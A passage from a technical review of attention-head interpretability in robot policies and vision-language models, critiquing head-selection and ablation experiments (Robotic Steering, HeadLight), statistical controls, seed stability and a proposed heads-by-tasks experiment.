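| **Full fine-tuning** | | |
| Marker into mug | 45 | 60 |
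| Pressing a button hard | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Cube into bowl | 55 | 72.5 |

With 40 trials on each side, a gap of ten points is about one standard error. But Robotic Steering does better in all eight rows, so luck in individual trials is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Several rows depend on the same fine-tuned policies, and the trials don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

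The project page attributes the better result on the unseen task to LoRA's "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that fine-tuning damaged skills the policy already had. The comparison with LoRA alone doesn't establish this. Forgetting would make the robot pick up mugs less often than before fine-tuning, so testing for it requires the original policy's success rate on that task.

#### What else differs between the two methods

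Robotic Steering differs from the LoRA baseline in more than its choice of heads. The baseline trains corrections in the backbone and the action expert, and also trains the vision encoder. Robotic Steering freezes the encoder and the expert. In the backbone, it trains the query and output weights of the selected heads, the feed-forward layers and some smaller parts, such as the layers that convert actions into tokens and back. It trains 22 times fewer parameters than the baseline and takes 21 percent less time, but a good part of that saving probably comes from freezing the vision encoder.

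The selected heads are a tiny fraction of what Robotic Steering trains. For full fine-tuning, the paper lists 12,799.5 million trainable parameters for the standard method and 9,012.5 million for Robotic Steering. These numbers look like megabytes, at four bytes per parameter, since π0.5 has only about 3.3 billion parameters. In either unit, Robotic Steering trains 70 percent as much as the standard method. Twenty backbone heads have about 21 million weights of their own, less than one percent of what Robotic Steering trains. Its advantage over standard fine-tuning could therefore come from freezing part of the model, with the selected heads playing little role.

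One Robotic Steering experiment varied only the number of heads trained and kept the same parts frozen throughout. On the marker task, the policy reached 72.5 percent with 20 heads and 45 percent with all 144, and both smaller and larger numbers of heads did worse than 20. Training fewer heads seems to help, but this may simply be because training more weights leads to more overfitting when there are only 20 demonstrations. Robotic Steering also chose 20 heads because that number worked best on this task, so 72.5 percent is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

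#### Heads selected by ablation

The researchers tried two other ways of selecting heads for the marker task. One used REINFORCE, a gradient-based method, to search for a good list of heads. The other was a form of head ablation. They added noise to one head at a time, measured how much worse the policy did on the 20 demonstrations, and selected the heads where noise worsened performance the most.

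Fine-tuning the heads found by ablation gave 15 percent success, compared with 80 percent for the heads found by nearest neighbours. Yet Mitra and colleagues write that all three methods reach "comparable task success rates" and recommend nearest neighbours mainly because it is faster. The gap of 65 points over 40 trials is more than seven standard errors. The 80 percent figure differs from the 72.5 percent that the paper gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same set-up, so there may be an error in the table.

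If the text is right, three quite different ways of selecting heads work about equally well, and the choice of heads may hardly matter. But the choice matters a great deal if the numbers are right, because training the heads found by ablation would have barely improved on the 10 percent of trials in which π0.5 completed the marker task without fine-tuning, even though the feed-forward layers were presumably being trained too.

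One plausible reason ablation might select poor heads for training is that the researchers ran it on a policy that still failed the task nine times out of ten. Adding noise to a head therefore tests whether the head matters to a policy that mostly fails, and a head that matters to it need not be a good place to teach the task. Nearest-neighbour scoring never checks whether a head affects the actions, so it could select heads in the last layer of the backbone, where retraining can't change what the robot does.

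#### The missing random-head control

Fine-tuning 20 randomly chosen heads, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the benefit comes from which heads are selected and how much comes from training fewer heads. The 2025 version of the paper includes random heads in its classification test, but its fine-tuning experiments compare only deliberate selections. The control could easily change the conclusion, since random heads accounted for most of the gain in one of Li and colleagues' tests on language models.

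Zhu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Robotic Steering, cite its conference version and describe the same procedure of ranking heads by nearest neighbours and retraining them with LoRA. Their own work on WAMs did include the control with random heads, which produced about 70% of the improvement.

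## Removing heads while the robot acts

In a head ablation, the experimenter tests whether a task needs a head by replacing the head's output throughout each episode and counting how often the robot still succeeds. The result depends on what replaces the output, how many heads are removed at once, what the experimenter measures and which other heads serve as a comparison.

### Zero, mean or noise

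The usual replacements for a head's output $z_h$ are zero, its average over many recorded observations, and a noisy version of itself:

$$z_h \to 0, \qquad z_h \to \bar{z}_h, \qquad z_h \to z_h + \varepsilon$$

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but this also removes any part of the output that is the same in every situation, which later layers have adapted to. A head could therefore look essential just because it supplies a constant, as the start marker in π0.5 seems to do.

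Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies. In a multi-task policy, the result depends on which episodes go into the average. Suppose a head outputs one vector throughout every drawer episode and another throughout every marker episode. If the average covers only drawer episodes, ablating the head in a drawer episode changes nothing. Averaging over both tasks removes the difference between the two vectors, as a test for task heads requires.

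Adding noise to a head's output requires no reference data, but the experimenter has to choose how much to add. Every head looks dispensable if there is too little noise, while too much can disrupt the later layers regardless of what the head was doing.

A head's output $z_h$ has to be replaced before the output projection $O_h$, because the layer's attention output is the sum $\sum_h O_h z_h$, in which the heads are already mixed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of this sum, which removes a little of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, the effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the five heads each ranked as most important did not overlap.

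### One head at a time is expensive

Removing each of the 144 heads in π0.5's action expert, one at a time, and running 50 episodes on each of ten tasks takes 72,000 episodes. At half a minute per episode, that is 600 hours of simulation.

Even this would give imprecise results. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of its success rate over $n$ independent episodes is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

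and the standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. The table gives both, in percentage points.

| Episodes per condition | One rate near 50% | Difference, both near 50% | Difference, both near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

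Running both policies on identical scenes usually reduces the error in the difference between their success rates, because scenes where both succeed or both fail add no noise. Most papers report only the success rates, so readers have to use the formula for independent episodes.

With 50 episodes for each combination of head and task, removing a head would have to lower the success rate by about 20 percentage points to stand out from noise. There are also 1,440 combinations, so testing each one at the 5 percent level would flag about 72 of them even if no head mattered.

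Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that do the same job, because one can take over when another is removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of work on language models, lists both specialisation and massive redundancy among the field's robust findings. Removing heads in groups addresses this, but 144 heads form 10,296 possible pairs and far more groups of 20, so an experimenter needs a way to choose which groups to test that takes little compute.

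#### Screening on recordings

The easier way is to remove each head while the policy processes recorded observations and measure how much the error in its predicted actions rises. This takes one extra pass over the recordings per head and no robot episodes. The error is also continuous, so it can reveal damage that a success rate would miss. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 answered none of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall, but the probability it gave to the right answers still could. Similarly, if a robot stacks three blocks in only one episode out of ten, its success rate has little room to fall, but its action error can still rise.

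Researchers can use recordings to identify the parts of a policy that matter in closed-loop control. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports a test on MolmoBot, a policy whose action expert reads from all 36 layers of its backbone. At the first timestep of an episode, the researchers replaced the expert's inputs from the backbone with those from another run. Replacing the input from layer 24 alone moved the predicted path more than halfway towards a different object. They then fine-tuned policies whose expert could read only one layer. The layer-24 policy averaged 44.5 percent success over 3,000 episodes and the layer-12 policy averaged 17.8 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for the original.

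The experiment removed layers, not heads, and fine-tuning then gave each policy a chance to adapt to the removal. Screening single heads could still fail in ways this experiment would not reveal. Demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a head that helps the robot recover from a bad grasp will seem useless when screened on them. Adding observations from the policy's own episodes, including failed ones, would help identify such heads.

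Closed-loop success rates can also mislead, because they depend on how the simulator detects success. Zhu and colleagues left out a microwave-opening task because the simulator checked only the door's angle, and the door was so light that a bump could swing it open. When they replayed the episodes, they found that about 90 percent of the successes had happened this way. On such a task, an ablation could destroy the intended skill and barely change the success rate.

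### Which random heads?

Removing any 20 heads may hurt a policy, so a test that removes 20 selected heads needs a comparison with 20 random ones. Matching only the number is not enough, because if the selected heads are mostly in the middle layers, the damage may reflect the importance of those layers. A layer-matched control addresses this by removing as many random heads from each layer as the selected group has there.

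Huang compared removing each of the five selected heads with removing random heads and heads from the same layers. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head and 0.051 for a layer-matched one, so the heads' layers explained little of the effect. Huang removed the heads one at a time, and nobody removed all five together.

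The number of random groups matters too. If $b$ out of $R$ random groups do at least as much damage as the selected group, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

A single random group can never give a value below 0.5. Twenty groups can reach 0.048 and 250 can reach 0.004.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show that comparing selected heads with a single random group can be misleading. They tested groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that does not control a robot. In one test, they forced a group's attention towards one part of an image and measured how far the answer followed. Individual random groups, matched to the selected heads by layer, scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, while the twelve groups selected for attending to the right region scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Depending on which random group was used for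 comparison, the selected heads could have looked either very effective or useless.

Another test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. The random groups averaged close to zero, and the best two of the selected groups scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the mean of 250 random groups. The number of random groups a study needs therefore depends on the intervention, and a researcher has to draw several to learn how much their scores vary.

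None of these controls shows that a head serves only one task, so Huang compared how much removing the selected heads harmed copying and arithmetic. The heads looked somewhat specific to copying (p = 0.078), but a larger rerun weakened that result (p = 0.274). In the rerun, removing the same heads again harmed copying far more than removing random ones.

### Heads for the next target and heads for motion

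Zhu and colleagues ran the most thorough published closed-loop test of attention heads in a robot policy. They use their method, HeadLight, to find heads for two functions that most manipulation tasks share, whereas Robotic Steering selects heads separately for each task. The two functions are finding where the next grasp or release will happen and following how things move. The main experiments use Zero-WAM, which has 720 video heads (30 layers of 24). They score each head for both functions on a few recorded episodes per task.

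#### The masking score

For each frame, the simulator gives the place where the gripper will next grasp, press or release something. Zhu and colleagues find the video token $T$ that covers this place, delete it from the head's attention, rescale the remaining weights and measure the relative change in the head's output. For a single query, the formula from the first section turns this into

$$D_h(T) = \frac{\lVert z - \bar{v}\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac{a^2\,\lVert v_T - \bar{v}\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

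where $a$ is the attention to the target, $v_T$ the target's value and $\bar{v}$ the output without it.

A head could pass this test without following the next target, so the researchers also delete four kinds of control token from the same frame. The last column shows, for an invented head, how many times more the output changes when the target is deleted than when a control is deleted.

| Control token | What the head may really do | Target ÷ control |
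|---|---|---|
| Random place | React to any deletion | 8 |
| Place as far from the gripper as the target | Attend near the gripper | 4 |
| Previous target | Attend to where the robot has been | 2 |
| Target after next | Attend to all objects the task involves | 5 |

The head's score is the logarithm of the smallest ratio:

$$S_N(h) = \min_c \log\frac{\mathbb{E}[D_h(T)]}{\mathbb{E}[D_h(C_c)]}$$

Here $C_c$ is the control token of kind $c$, and the averages run over frames. The invented head scores $\log 2$, or about 0.7, because the previous target still affects it half as much as the next one. Taking the minimum makes the rule strict, since a strong result on one control can't offset a failure on another. The researchers call the 24 heads with the highest scores Next-Interaction Heads.

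#### The optical-flow score

Optical flow is an estimate of how each part of an image moves between frames. To compare it with a head's attention, Zhu and colleagues take a patch $p$ in one frame and look at where the head attends in the previous frame:

$$\hat{u}_h(p) = \sum_{p'} \bar{A}_h(p,p')\,(x_p - x_{p'})$$

Here $\bar{A}_h(p,p')$ is the attention from patch $p$ to the earlier patch $p'$, rescaled to sum to one, and $x_p$ is the position of patch $p$. If the gripper has moved two patches to the right and the head attends to the gripper's earlier position, $\hat{u}_h$ points two patches to the right. If the head attends from a patch to the earlier patch at the same position, $\hat{u}_h$ is zero.

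The score is the average cosine similarity between $\hat{u}_h$ and the optical flow, over patches that move more than a quarter of a patch. The cosine ignores length, so a head can score well if the direction is right but the distance is badly wrong. The 48 highest-scoring heads are the Motion Heads.

### What removing them did

Zhu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Zero-WAM on the 43 RoboTwin training tasks, then zeroed each group of heads and ran the policy on the six other tasks. They ran 300 trials per task, in three sets of 100 scenes. The table shows success rates in percent.

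| Heads removed | Object on scale | Stamp seal | Stapler to pad | Bread in basket | Empty cup | Stack three blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.33 | 73.33 | 85.33 | 42.67 | 91.33 | 11.33 | 57.89 |
| 24 random | 44.33 | 52.00 | 84.33 | 40.00 | 92.33 | 10.33 | 53.89 |
| 24 Next-Interaction | 26.00 | 38.00 | 64.67 | 24.33 | 90.33 | 0.33 | 40.61 |
| 48 random | 37.00 | 55.00 | 72.00 | 30.33 | 80.00 | 10.00 | 47.39 |
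| 48 Motion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The Next-Interaction Heads make up 3 percent of the video heads, and removing them lowered the success rate by 13 points more than removing 24 random heads did. The sampling error of that difference is only about 1.4 points. Without the Motion Heads, the robot succeeded in 17 of 1,800 episodes.

On the cup task, removing the Next-Interaction Heads lowered success only from 91.33 to 90.33 percent. The difference from removing random heads was 2 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the paper is wrong to state that removing either group does substantially more damage than removing random heads on every task. The small effect is surprising because placing a cup requires a grasp and a release, like the other tasks. Perhaps other heads can also locate the cup, or the robot can complete the task by repeating movements learned in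 training.

On the stamp task, removing 24 random heads lowered the score by 21 points, more than half of the 35-point drop from removing the Next-Interaction Heads. Removing 48 random heads did no more damage. Either this task is unusually fragile or the random group of 24 happened to include heads that it needs. The paper gives one random-head result for each group size and matches the random heads to the selected ones only by number, although the selected heads lie mostly in the middle layers. The gap for the Motion Heads is so large that a different random group would probably not change the conclusion. For the Next-Interaction Heads, a comparison with several layer-matched random groups would be a considerably better test.

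Block stacking had the largest relative loss of any task, with successes falling from 34 to 1 in 300 trials, compared with 31 when random heads were removed. The absolute drop looks small because the intact policy rarely stacks the blocks successfully.

Zhu and colleagues zeroed the video heads' outputs, but each action head still reads the keys and values of its paired video head. The results therefore measure only the effect of removing those outputs from later layers, and miss what the action heads get directly from the keys and values. The researchers also used only zero ablation, so they can't rule out that the Motion Heads supply a constant that later layers need to work. Replacing the outputs with their averages would test this.

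#### Are these two separate groups?

In Zero-WAM, no head belongs to both groups. This could be due to chance, because two random groups of 24 and 48 heads out of 720 would share only 1.6 heads on average and none about 19 percent of the time. In LingBot-VA, the other model that Zhu and colleagues adapted, the two groups share two heads, about as many as expected by chance.

The scores of all 720 heads are better evidence. In both models, heads that score high for the next target tend to score low for motion. Some of this may follow from the definitions, though, since it would be hard for one head to score well on both tests. A head scores well on the masking test if many patches attend to one place, and on the flow test if each patch attends to its own earlier position.

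Prediction errors on recordings suggest only a single dissociation. Removing the Next-Interaction Heads raised the error in predicted actions but left the error in predicted video close to its level when random heads were removed. Removing the Motion Heads raised both errors. This could happen if any damage affects action prediction more than video prediction, and removing the Motion Heads does more damage. For a double dissociation, removing the Motion Heads would have to raise the video error more than the action error, with both measured on a comparable scale.

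The robot's failures suggest a clearer separation. Without Next-Interaction Heads, the gripper tended to miss its target, and without Motion Heads, objects looked ghostly in the predicted video and the arm stalled. The paper illustrates these failures with examples. Raters who did not know which heads were missing could sort a few hundred failed episodes by type. The counts could show a double dissociation, in which removing each group of heads impairs one function but not the other.

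They would still not show whether heads specialise by task, because both scores average over tasks. The same 24 heads follow whatever the robot has to grasp or release next, and removing them harms performance on five very different tasks. These heads resemble the "finding what to grasp next" heads in the earlier table, except that they also locate where to release the object.

### The same test on four other models

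Zhu and colleagues also found both kinds of head in four more WAMs and removed them without fine-tuning. They tested the models on tasks the models were trained on, with 5,000 episodes per condition for Fast-WAM and Motus and 2,000 for the other two. Each group had 18 to 48 heads. The table gives success rates in percent, and each column of random heads shows the result of removing as many heads as are in the group to its right.

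| Model and benchmark | Intact | Random | Next-Interaction | Random | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 91.9 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 88.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenWAM-α, LIBERO | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Cosmos3-Edge, LIBERO | 98.0 | 81.9 | 51.7 | 96.6 | 37.5 |

In Cosmos3-Edge, removing either group does far more harm than removing random heads. In Motus, the results of removing the Next-Interaction Heads and removing random heads differ by 0.4 points, less than one standard error. In OpenWAM-α, removing the Motion Heads lowers performance by about one point more than removing random heads. A head can therefore score highly for tracking the next target or the motion of a scene and still hardly matter to the policy.

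The researchers attribute the differences to how each model passes information to its actions. In Fast-WAM, OpenWAM-α and Cosmos3-Edge, the current image reaches the actions only through the video part, so damaging target-finding there affects the actions. Motus has another branch, built on a vision-language model, that also processes the current image and the instruction. This branch can supply the target's location to the actions.

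Motion Heads should matter when actions depend on predicted future frames. Fast-WAM generates no future frames while it controls the robot. OpenWAM-α does, but its actions can also use the current frame directly, and it takes a new observation after executing 10 of its 32 planned actions. Motus and Cosmos3-Edge execute the whole plan before taking a new observation, which gives errors in the predicted motion more time to build up. Zero-WAM generates the video first and derives its actions from it, and removing Motion Heads reduces its performance the most.

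The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the five models differ in many other ways. They could test it without training anything. If it is right, removing OpenWAM-α's Motion Heads should reduce performance more when the robot executes all 32 actions before taking a new observation. Removing Motus's Next-Interaction Heads should start to reduce performance if information from the extra branch is blocked from reaching the actions.

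The Cosmos3-Edge results also show the problem with removing random heads. Removing 30 of them lowered performance by 16 points, while removing 19 lowered it by 1.4. Removing eleven more heads may be enough to cross some threshold, or the larger group may have included an important head by chance. Repeating the test with different random draws would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Does training these heads work better?

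After finding the heads, HeadLight adapts the 24 Next-Interaction Heads using only the error in predicted video, and the 48 action heads paired with the Motion Heads using only the error in predicted actions. Everything else stays fixed, including the Motion Heads, so only 1.1 percent of Zero-WAM's ten billion parameters are trained.

These are average success rates on the same six tasks, in percent. Zero-WAM without any of this training scores 44.95.

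| Heads trained | Selected | Equally many random |
|---|---|---|
| Next-Interaction only | 56.17 | 52.22 |
| Paired with Motion Heads only | 56.11 | 54.33 |
| Both | 62.28 | 57.33 |

Training randomly chosen heads gains 12 points, compared with 17 for HeadLight, and nearly matches full fine-tuning, which reaches 57.89. LoRA, with the same number of trained parameters spread over all heads, reaches 58.66. Most of the gain therefore comes from training a small part of the model on the 43 tasks, whichever part it is, and HeadLight's choice of heads adds about five points.

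Those five points are more than three times the sampling error over 1,800 trials. But the three sets of trials use different scenes and the same training run, so we don't know how much the gap would change if the models were retrained. The researchers also compared group sizes on these same six tasks, which slightly favours the selected heads, because training 24 Next-Interaction Heads beat training 12, 36 or 48. On a real Franka arm, HeadLight beat LoRA by 9 points with Zero-WAM and 11 with LingBot-VA on four new tasks, with 80 trials for each method. Each gap is less than two standard errors, and the real-robot comparison did not include random heads.

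The training result for the Motion Heads does not confirm the ablation result a second time, because the ablation removed video heads and the training changed the action heads that read from those video heads.

### A heads-by-tasks experiment for a VLA

No published study appears to have selected groups of heads for several tasks in a VLA, removed each group during closed-loop control and measured success on every task. *VLA-Trace* reports success on individual RoboTwin tasks, but its experiments block attention in whole layers. Grant and colleagues zeroed single layers of SmolVLA's action expert and report only a range of success rates for each LIBERO suite. On the Goal suite, success stayed between 60 and 83 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the intact model. On the long tasks, it fell from 41.2 percent to between 0 and 33 percent. The long tasks seem to need every layer, but this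 could just mean that they are harder.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, come closer to testing whether heads specialise by task. They removed attention heads and other parts from OpenVLA and π0.5 without retraining, then measured success on each LIBERO suite. Their final scheme removes 12 to 30 percent of the parameters and keeps about 90 percent of the performance. But they grouped heads by how much the weights had changed when a vision-language model was trained into a robot policy, so the groups don't correspond to tasks.

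The missing experiment is feasible in simulation. It could use the 144 heads of π0.5's action expert and four tasks in one scene: putting a mug or a marker onto a shelf or into a drawer. Only the instruction would differ between tasks. The intact policy should complete between 60 and 90 percent of episodes on each task, so that success rates have room to fall when heads are removed.

For each head $h$ and task $t$, the experimenter would replace the head's output with its average over all four tasks and record the rise in action error, $e_h(t)$, on recorded episodes. Cai and colleagues drew up such a map of heads and tasks for their small transformers. Dividing each rise by the average for that task would correct for fragile tasks. Heads that matter everywhere would still top every list, so the experimenter would rank them by

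$$s_h(t) = e_h(t) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t' \neq t} e_h(t')$$

and take the top 15 for each task. Each group would then need 20 random groups matched by layer, drawn from heads outside it. The closed-loop part would look like this:

| Condition | Groups | Tasks | Episodes per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Heads selected for one task | 4 | 4 | 500 | 8,000 |
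| Matched random heads | 80 | 4 | 50 | 16,000 |

That comes to 26,000 episodes, a little over a third of the number needed to remove every head in turn on ten tasks. A 10-point difference between two selected groups on the same task would be about three standard errors.

Which tasks get worse when a group of heads is removed would show what those heads serve, as in the earlier table of heads for tasks, mugs and grasping. If removing the group for "mug onto shelf" also harms "marker onto shelf" but not "mug into drawer", the heads serve the shelf or the movement towards it. Removing the π0.5 head that Park and colleagues use to find the target would be a useful extra condition, at 2,000 episodes. A head that follows whatever the robot needs next should matter to all four tasks, or to none if other heads can replace it.

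An apparent preference for one task can fade with more data, as Huang's rerun shows. The experimenter should therefore fix the groups and the comparison in advance, then repeat the closed-loop part on new scenes.

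## Repeating the test on other training runs and on the pretrained model

Suppose an experimenter removes a group of backbone heads from π0, and the robot then fails only at tasks that involve mugs. The experimenter could easily misread this result, for two reasons. The heads' role could be an accident of one training run, and a second run on the same data might give that role to other heads or to none in particular. The role could also come entirely from PaliGemma, which learned to connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs before any robot training, and not from multi-task robot training.

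The experimenter can train the policy again with several random seeds to rule out specialisation that arose by chance in one run. To test whether the specialisation came from the pretrained model, they can examine the same heads before robot training and train another policy from scratch.

### Do the same heads matter in every run?

A random seed determines the parts of training left to chance, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. Mitra and colleagues selected heads again from different demonstrations, but used the same trained policy. Zhu and colleagues found the same kinds of head in several WAMs, which doesn't show what a second training run of any one model would produce.

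In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) ran an early test of this kind on a language model. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on nine language tasks, using five seeds for each. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the new output layer's starting values differed. After training, they removed the least important heads and feed-forward layers step by step, for as long as the model kept 90 percent of its performance. They measured importance by the sensitivity of the loss, as Li and colleagues later did.

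The surviving heads differed considerably between runs of the same task. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two runs agree on whether to keep a head, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if all runs keep the same heads and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. It was between 0.15 and 0.32 for every task. About half the heads survived, so two unrelated selections would agree on about 50 percent of heads. The runs agreed on roughly 58 to 66 percent. Most heads had similarly low importance, so it made little difference which of them were removed.

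As controls, the researchers used random parts of the network that were the same size, and parts made up mainly of what they had discarded. They tested all three as they were, then restored each one's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five seeds.

| Part of BERT kept | Sentence inference | Question matching | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
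| Everything | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Selected | 76 | 83 | 84 |
| Random | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| Mostly discarded | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| Selected, retrained | 80 | 89 | 87 |
| Random, retrained | 79 | 84 | 89 |
| Mostly discarded, retrained | 80 | 77 | 86 |

The selected parts beat random ones by 12 to 15 points in the trained model, so they mattered to it. After retraining, that advantage disappeared on two of the three tasks. Many different sets of heads can therefore learn the same task, and which set does so in a given training run depends partly on chance.

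Prasanna and colleagues also report that heads selected for different tasks overlapped more than independent selections would. For example, a paraphrase task and a question-matching task shared more than half of their selected parts. But when each selection keeps about half the heads, two selections would share about half of theirs by chance, so the excess may be small. The overlap also didn't follow the type of task, since one paraphrase task shared less with the other paraphrase task than with sentence inference. An experimenter who hadn't measured the agreement between seeds could easily mistake this variation for a difference between tasks.

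#### The same roles in different places

Later work suggests that the kinds of head a model learns vary less between training runs than their positions do. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four training runs of a small language model. Every run produced a head that attends to the current token, at least one that attends to the previous token and at least one induction head, which helps the model continue a sequence it has seen before. The number of each kind varied. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that previous-token heads in small Pythia models appear at similar points in training across seeds, but in different places in the network.

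Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this on a larger scale. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models, with 50 runs for each of the smaller ones and 5 for each of the 12-layer ones. For every head $h$ in one run, they searched the same layer of another run for the head $h'$ with the most similar attention:

$$s_h = \max_{h'} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\left(A_h(p),\, A'_{h'}(p)\right)$$

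Here $A_h(p)$ is the head's full table of attention weights on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of 100 prompts. Averaging $s_h$ over the other runs gives the head's stability. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. A value of 0.70 indicates less similarity between runs than it seems to, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and taking the best match raises the score further.

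Bali and colleagues also found that heads were less stable on longer prompts and that unstable heads in deeper layers tended to matter more than the other heads in their layer. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. The heads that Zhu and colleagues selected in a robot policy may also be unstable, because they lie mostly in the middle layers and a robot policy processes hundreds of tokens at a time, compared with 5 to 50 in Bali's length test.

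A head's layer and number therefore mean little across independent runs. If an experimenter retrained π0's action expert from new random weights, the new head 3 of layer 12 would have no particular connection to the old one. The experimenter has to repeat the whole search in each run, using a criterion fixed in advance, and count the runs in which some head meets it. Heads with the same layer and number should still correspond in policies fine-tuned from the same robot checkpoint. An easy first check would be to see whether the target-finding head that Park and colleagues use in π0.5 also follows the target in the released DROID checkpoint. This would test whether the head keeps its role after fine-tuning, but not whether a head with that role would arise again in a new run.

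#### How many seeds?

Running more episodes with one policy doesn't replace training more policies, since 500 episodes with one checkpoint still describe a single training run. Suppose a role appears in all of $n$ runs. The lowest true frequency $p$ that the result doesn't rule out at the 5 percent level satisfies

$$p^n = 0.05$$

With five runs, $p$ is 0.55, so a training procedure that produces the role only slightly more than half the time could still produce it in all five.

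In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two VLA designs with five seeds each and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. The standard deviations of the success rates between runs were 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, about the same as the sampling error of a single score in the study (1.4 points), so retraining seems to have added little variation. If other policies vary as little, the five-point advantage that Zhu and colleagues found for training selected heads over random ones would probably remain after retraining. But policies that succeed equally often could still divide the work among their heads differently.

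### Specialised heads in vision-language models

A robot policy could plausibly inherit specialised heads from its pretrained model, because vision-language models already contain heads with distinct roles. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for eight functions, including recognising objects, recalling facts, mathematical reasoning and making decisions. They split 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones and labelled each with the function it requires. For every head and function, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether the model was answering a question that required that function.

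The classes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7 percent of heads exceeded 90 percent accuracy. The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary. Each classifier also received the average output of the head's whole layer along with the head's own output, so a high score doesn't depend on the head alone.

The researchers then reduced the outputs of the top 10 percent of heads for each function almost to zero, a much larger group than the 2 percent or fewer that passed the threshold for any one function. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on inference questions was 85 percent without the random heads and 1 percent without the selected ones. As a second control, they suppressed the heads selected for a different function, which generally did less damage. However, 18 percent of the selected heads in the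 7B model served more than one function.

The effect was much less consistent on standard benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues removed the object-recognition heads and tested the models on 200 questions from OK-VQA, which tests knowledge about images. Accuracy fell from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but stayed at 55 percent in the 7B version and rose slightly in two other models. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a significant drop in all models.

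#### Changing what a model writes

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, used a stricter control. Their method looks for heads whose output points towards words for a chosen concept, such as colours. A language model stores one vector per word or word fragment, which it uses to choose its output. The researchers collect the vectors for the concept's words in a matrix $D$ and approximate a head's outputs $H$ over many examples as

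$$H \approx WD$$

where $W$ says how much of each word vector the approximation uses. An algorithm adds one word at a time, choosing the one that best matches what the approximation still misses. The more of the head's variation the result explains, the higher the head ranks for the concept.

To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. For comparison, they drew ten random groups of other heads, matched by layer. In Mistral-7B, a text-only model, reversing eight heads (0.8 percent of the total) lowered performance more on questions whose answer is a country than on other questions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from image captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Amplifying 32 heads increased the number of words for the chosen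 concept by more than 60 percent.

Reversing a head pushes the output away from the concept, which is a stronger change than removing the head. The result therefore shows that these heads can control colour words, but not that the model needs them to produce those words.

Basile and colleagues also selected heads for several image-classification datasets and tested each group on the other datasets. This resembles the heads-by-tasks experiment missing for VLAs. Similar datasets shared more heads, and removing the heads selected for one dataset reduced performance more on datasets similar to it. The heads selected for handwritten digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. These heads therefore seem to help with reading numbers in general, which several tasks need.

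#### Gathering detail and holding the count

Different heads in a vision-language model can also handle different stages of one task. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 100 pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots. They copied one head's output at a time from the run on one image into the run on the other and measured how much this shifted the model's answer. Of the 784 heads, 43 shifted it enough to pass their threshold.

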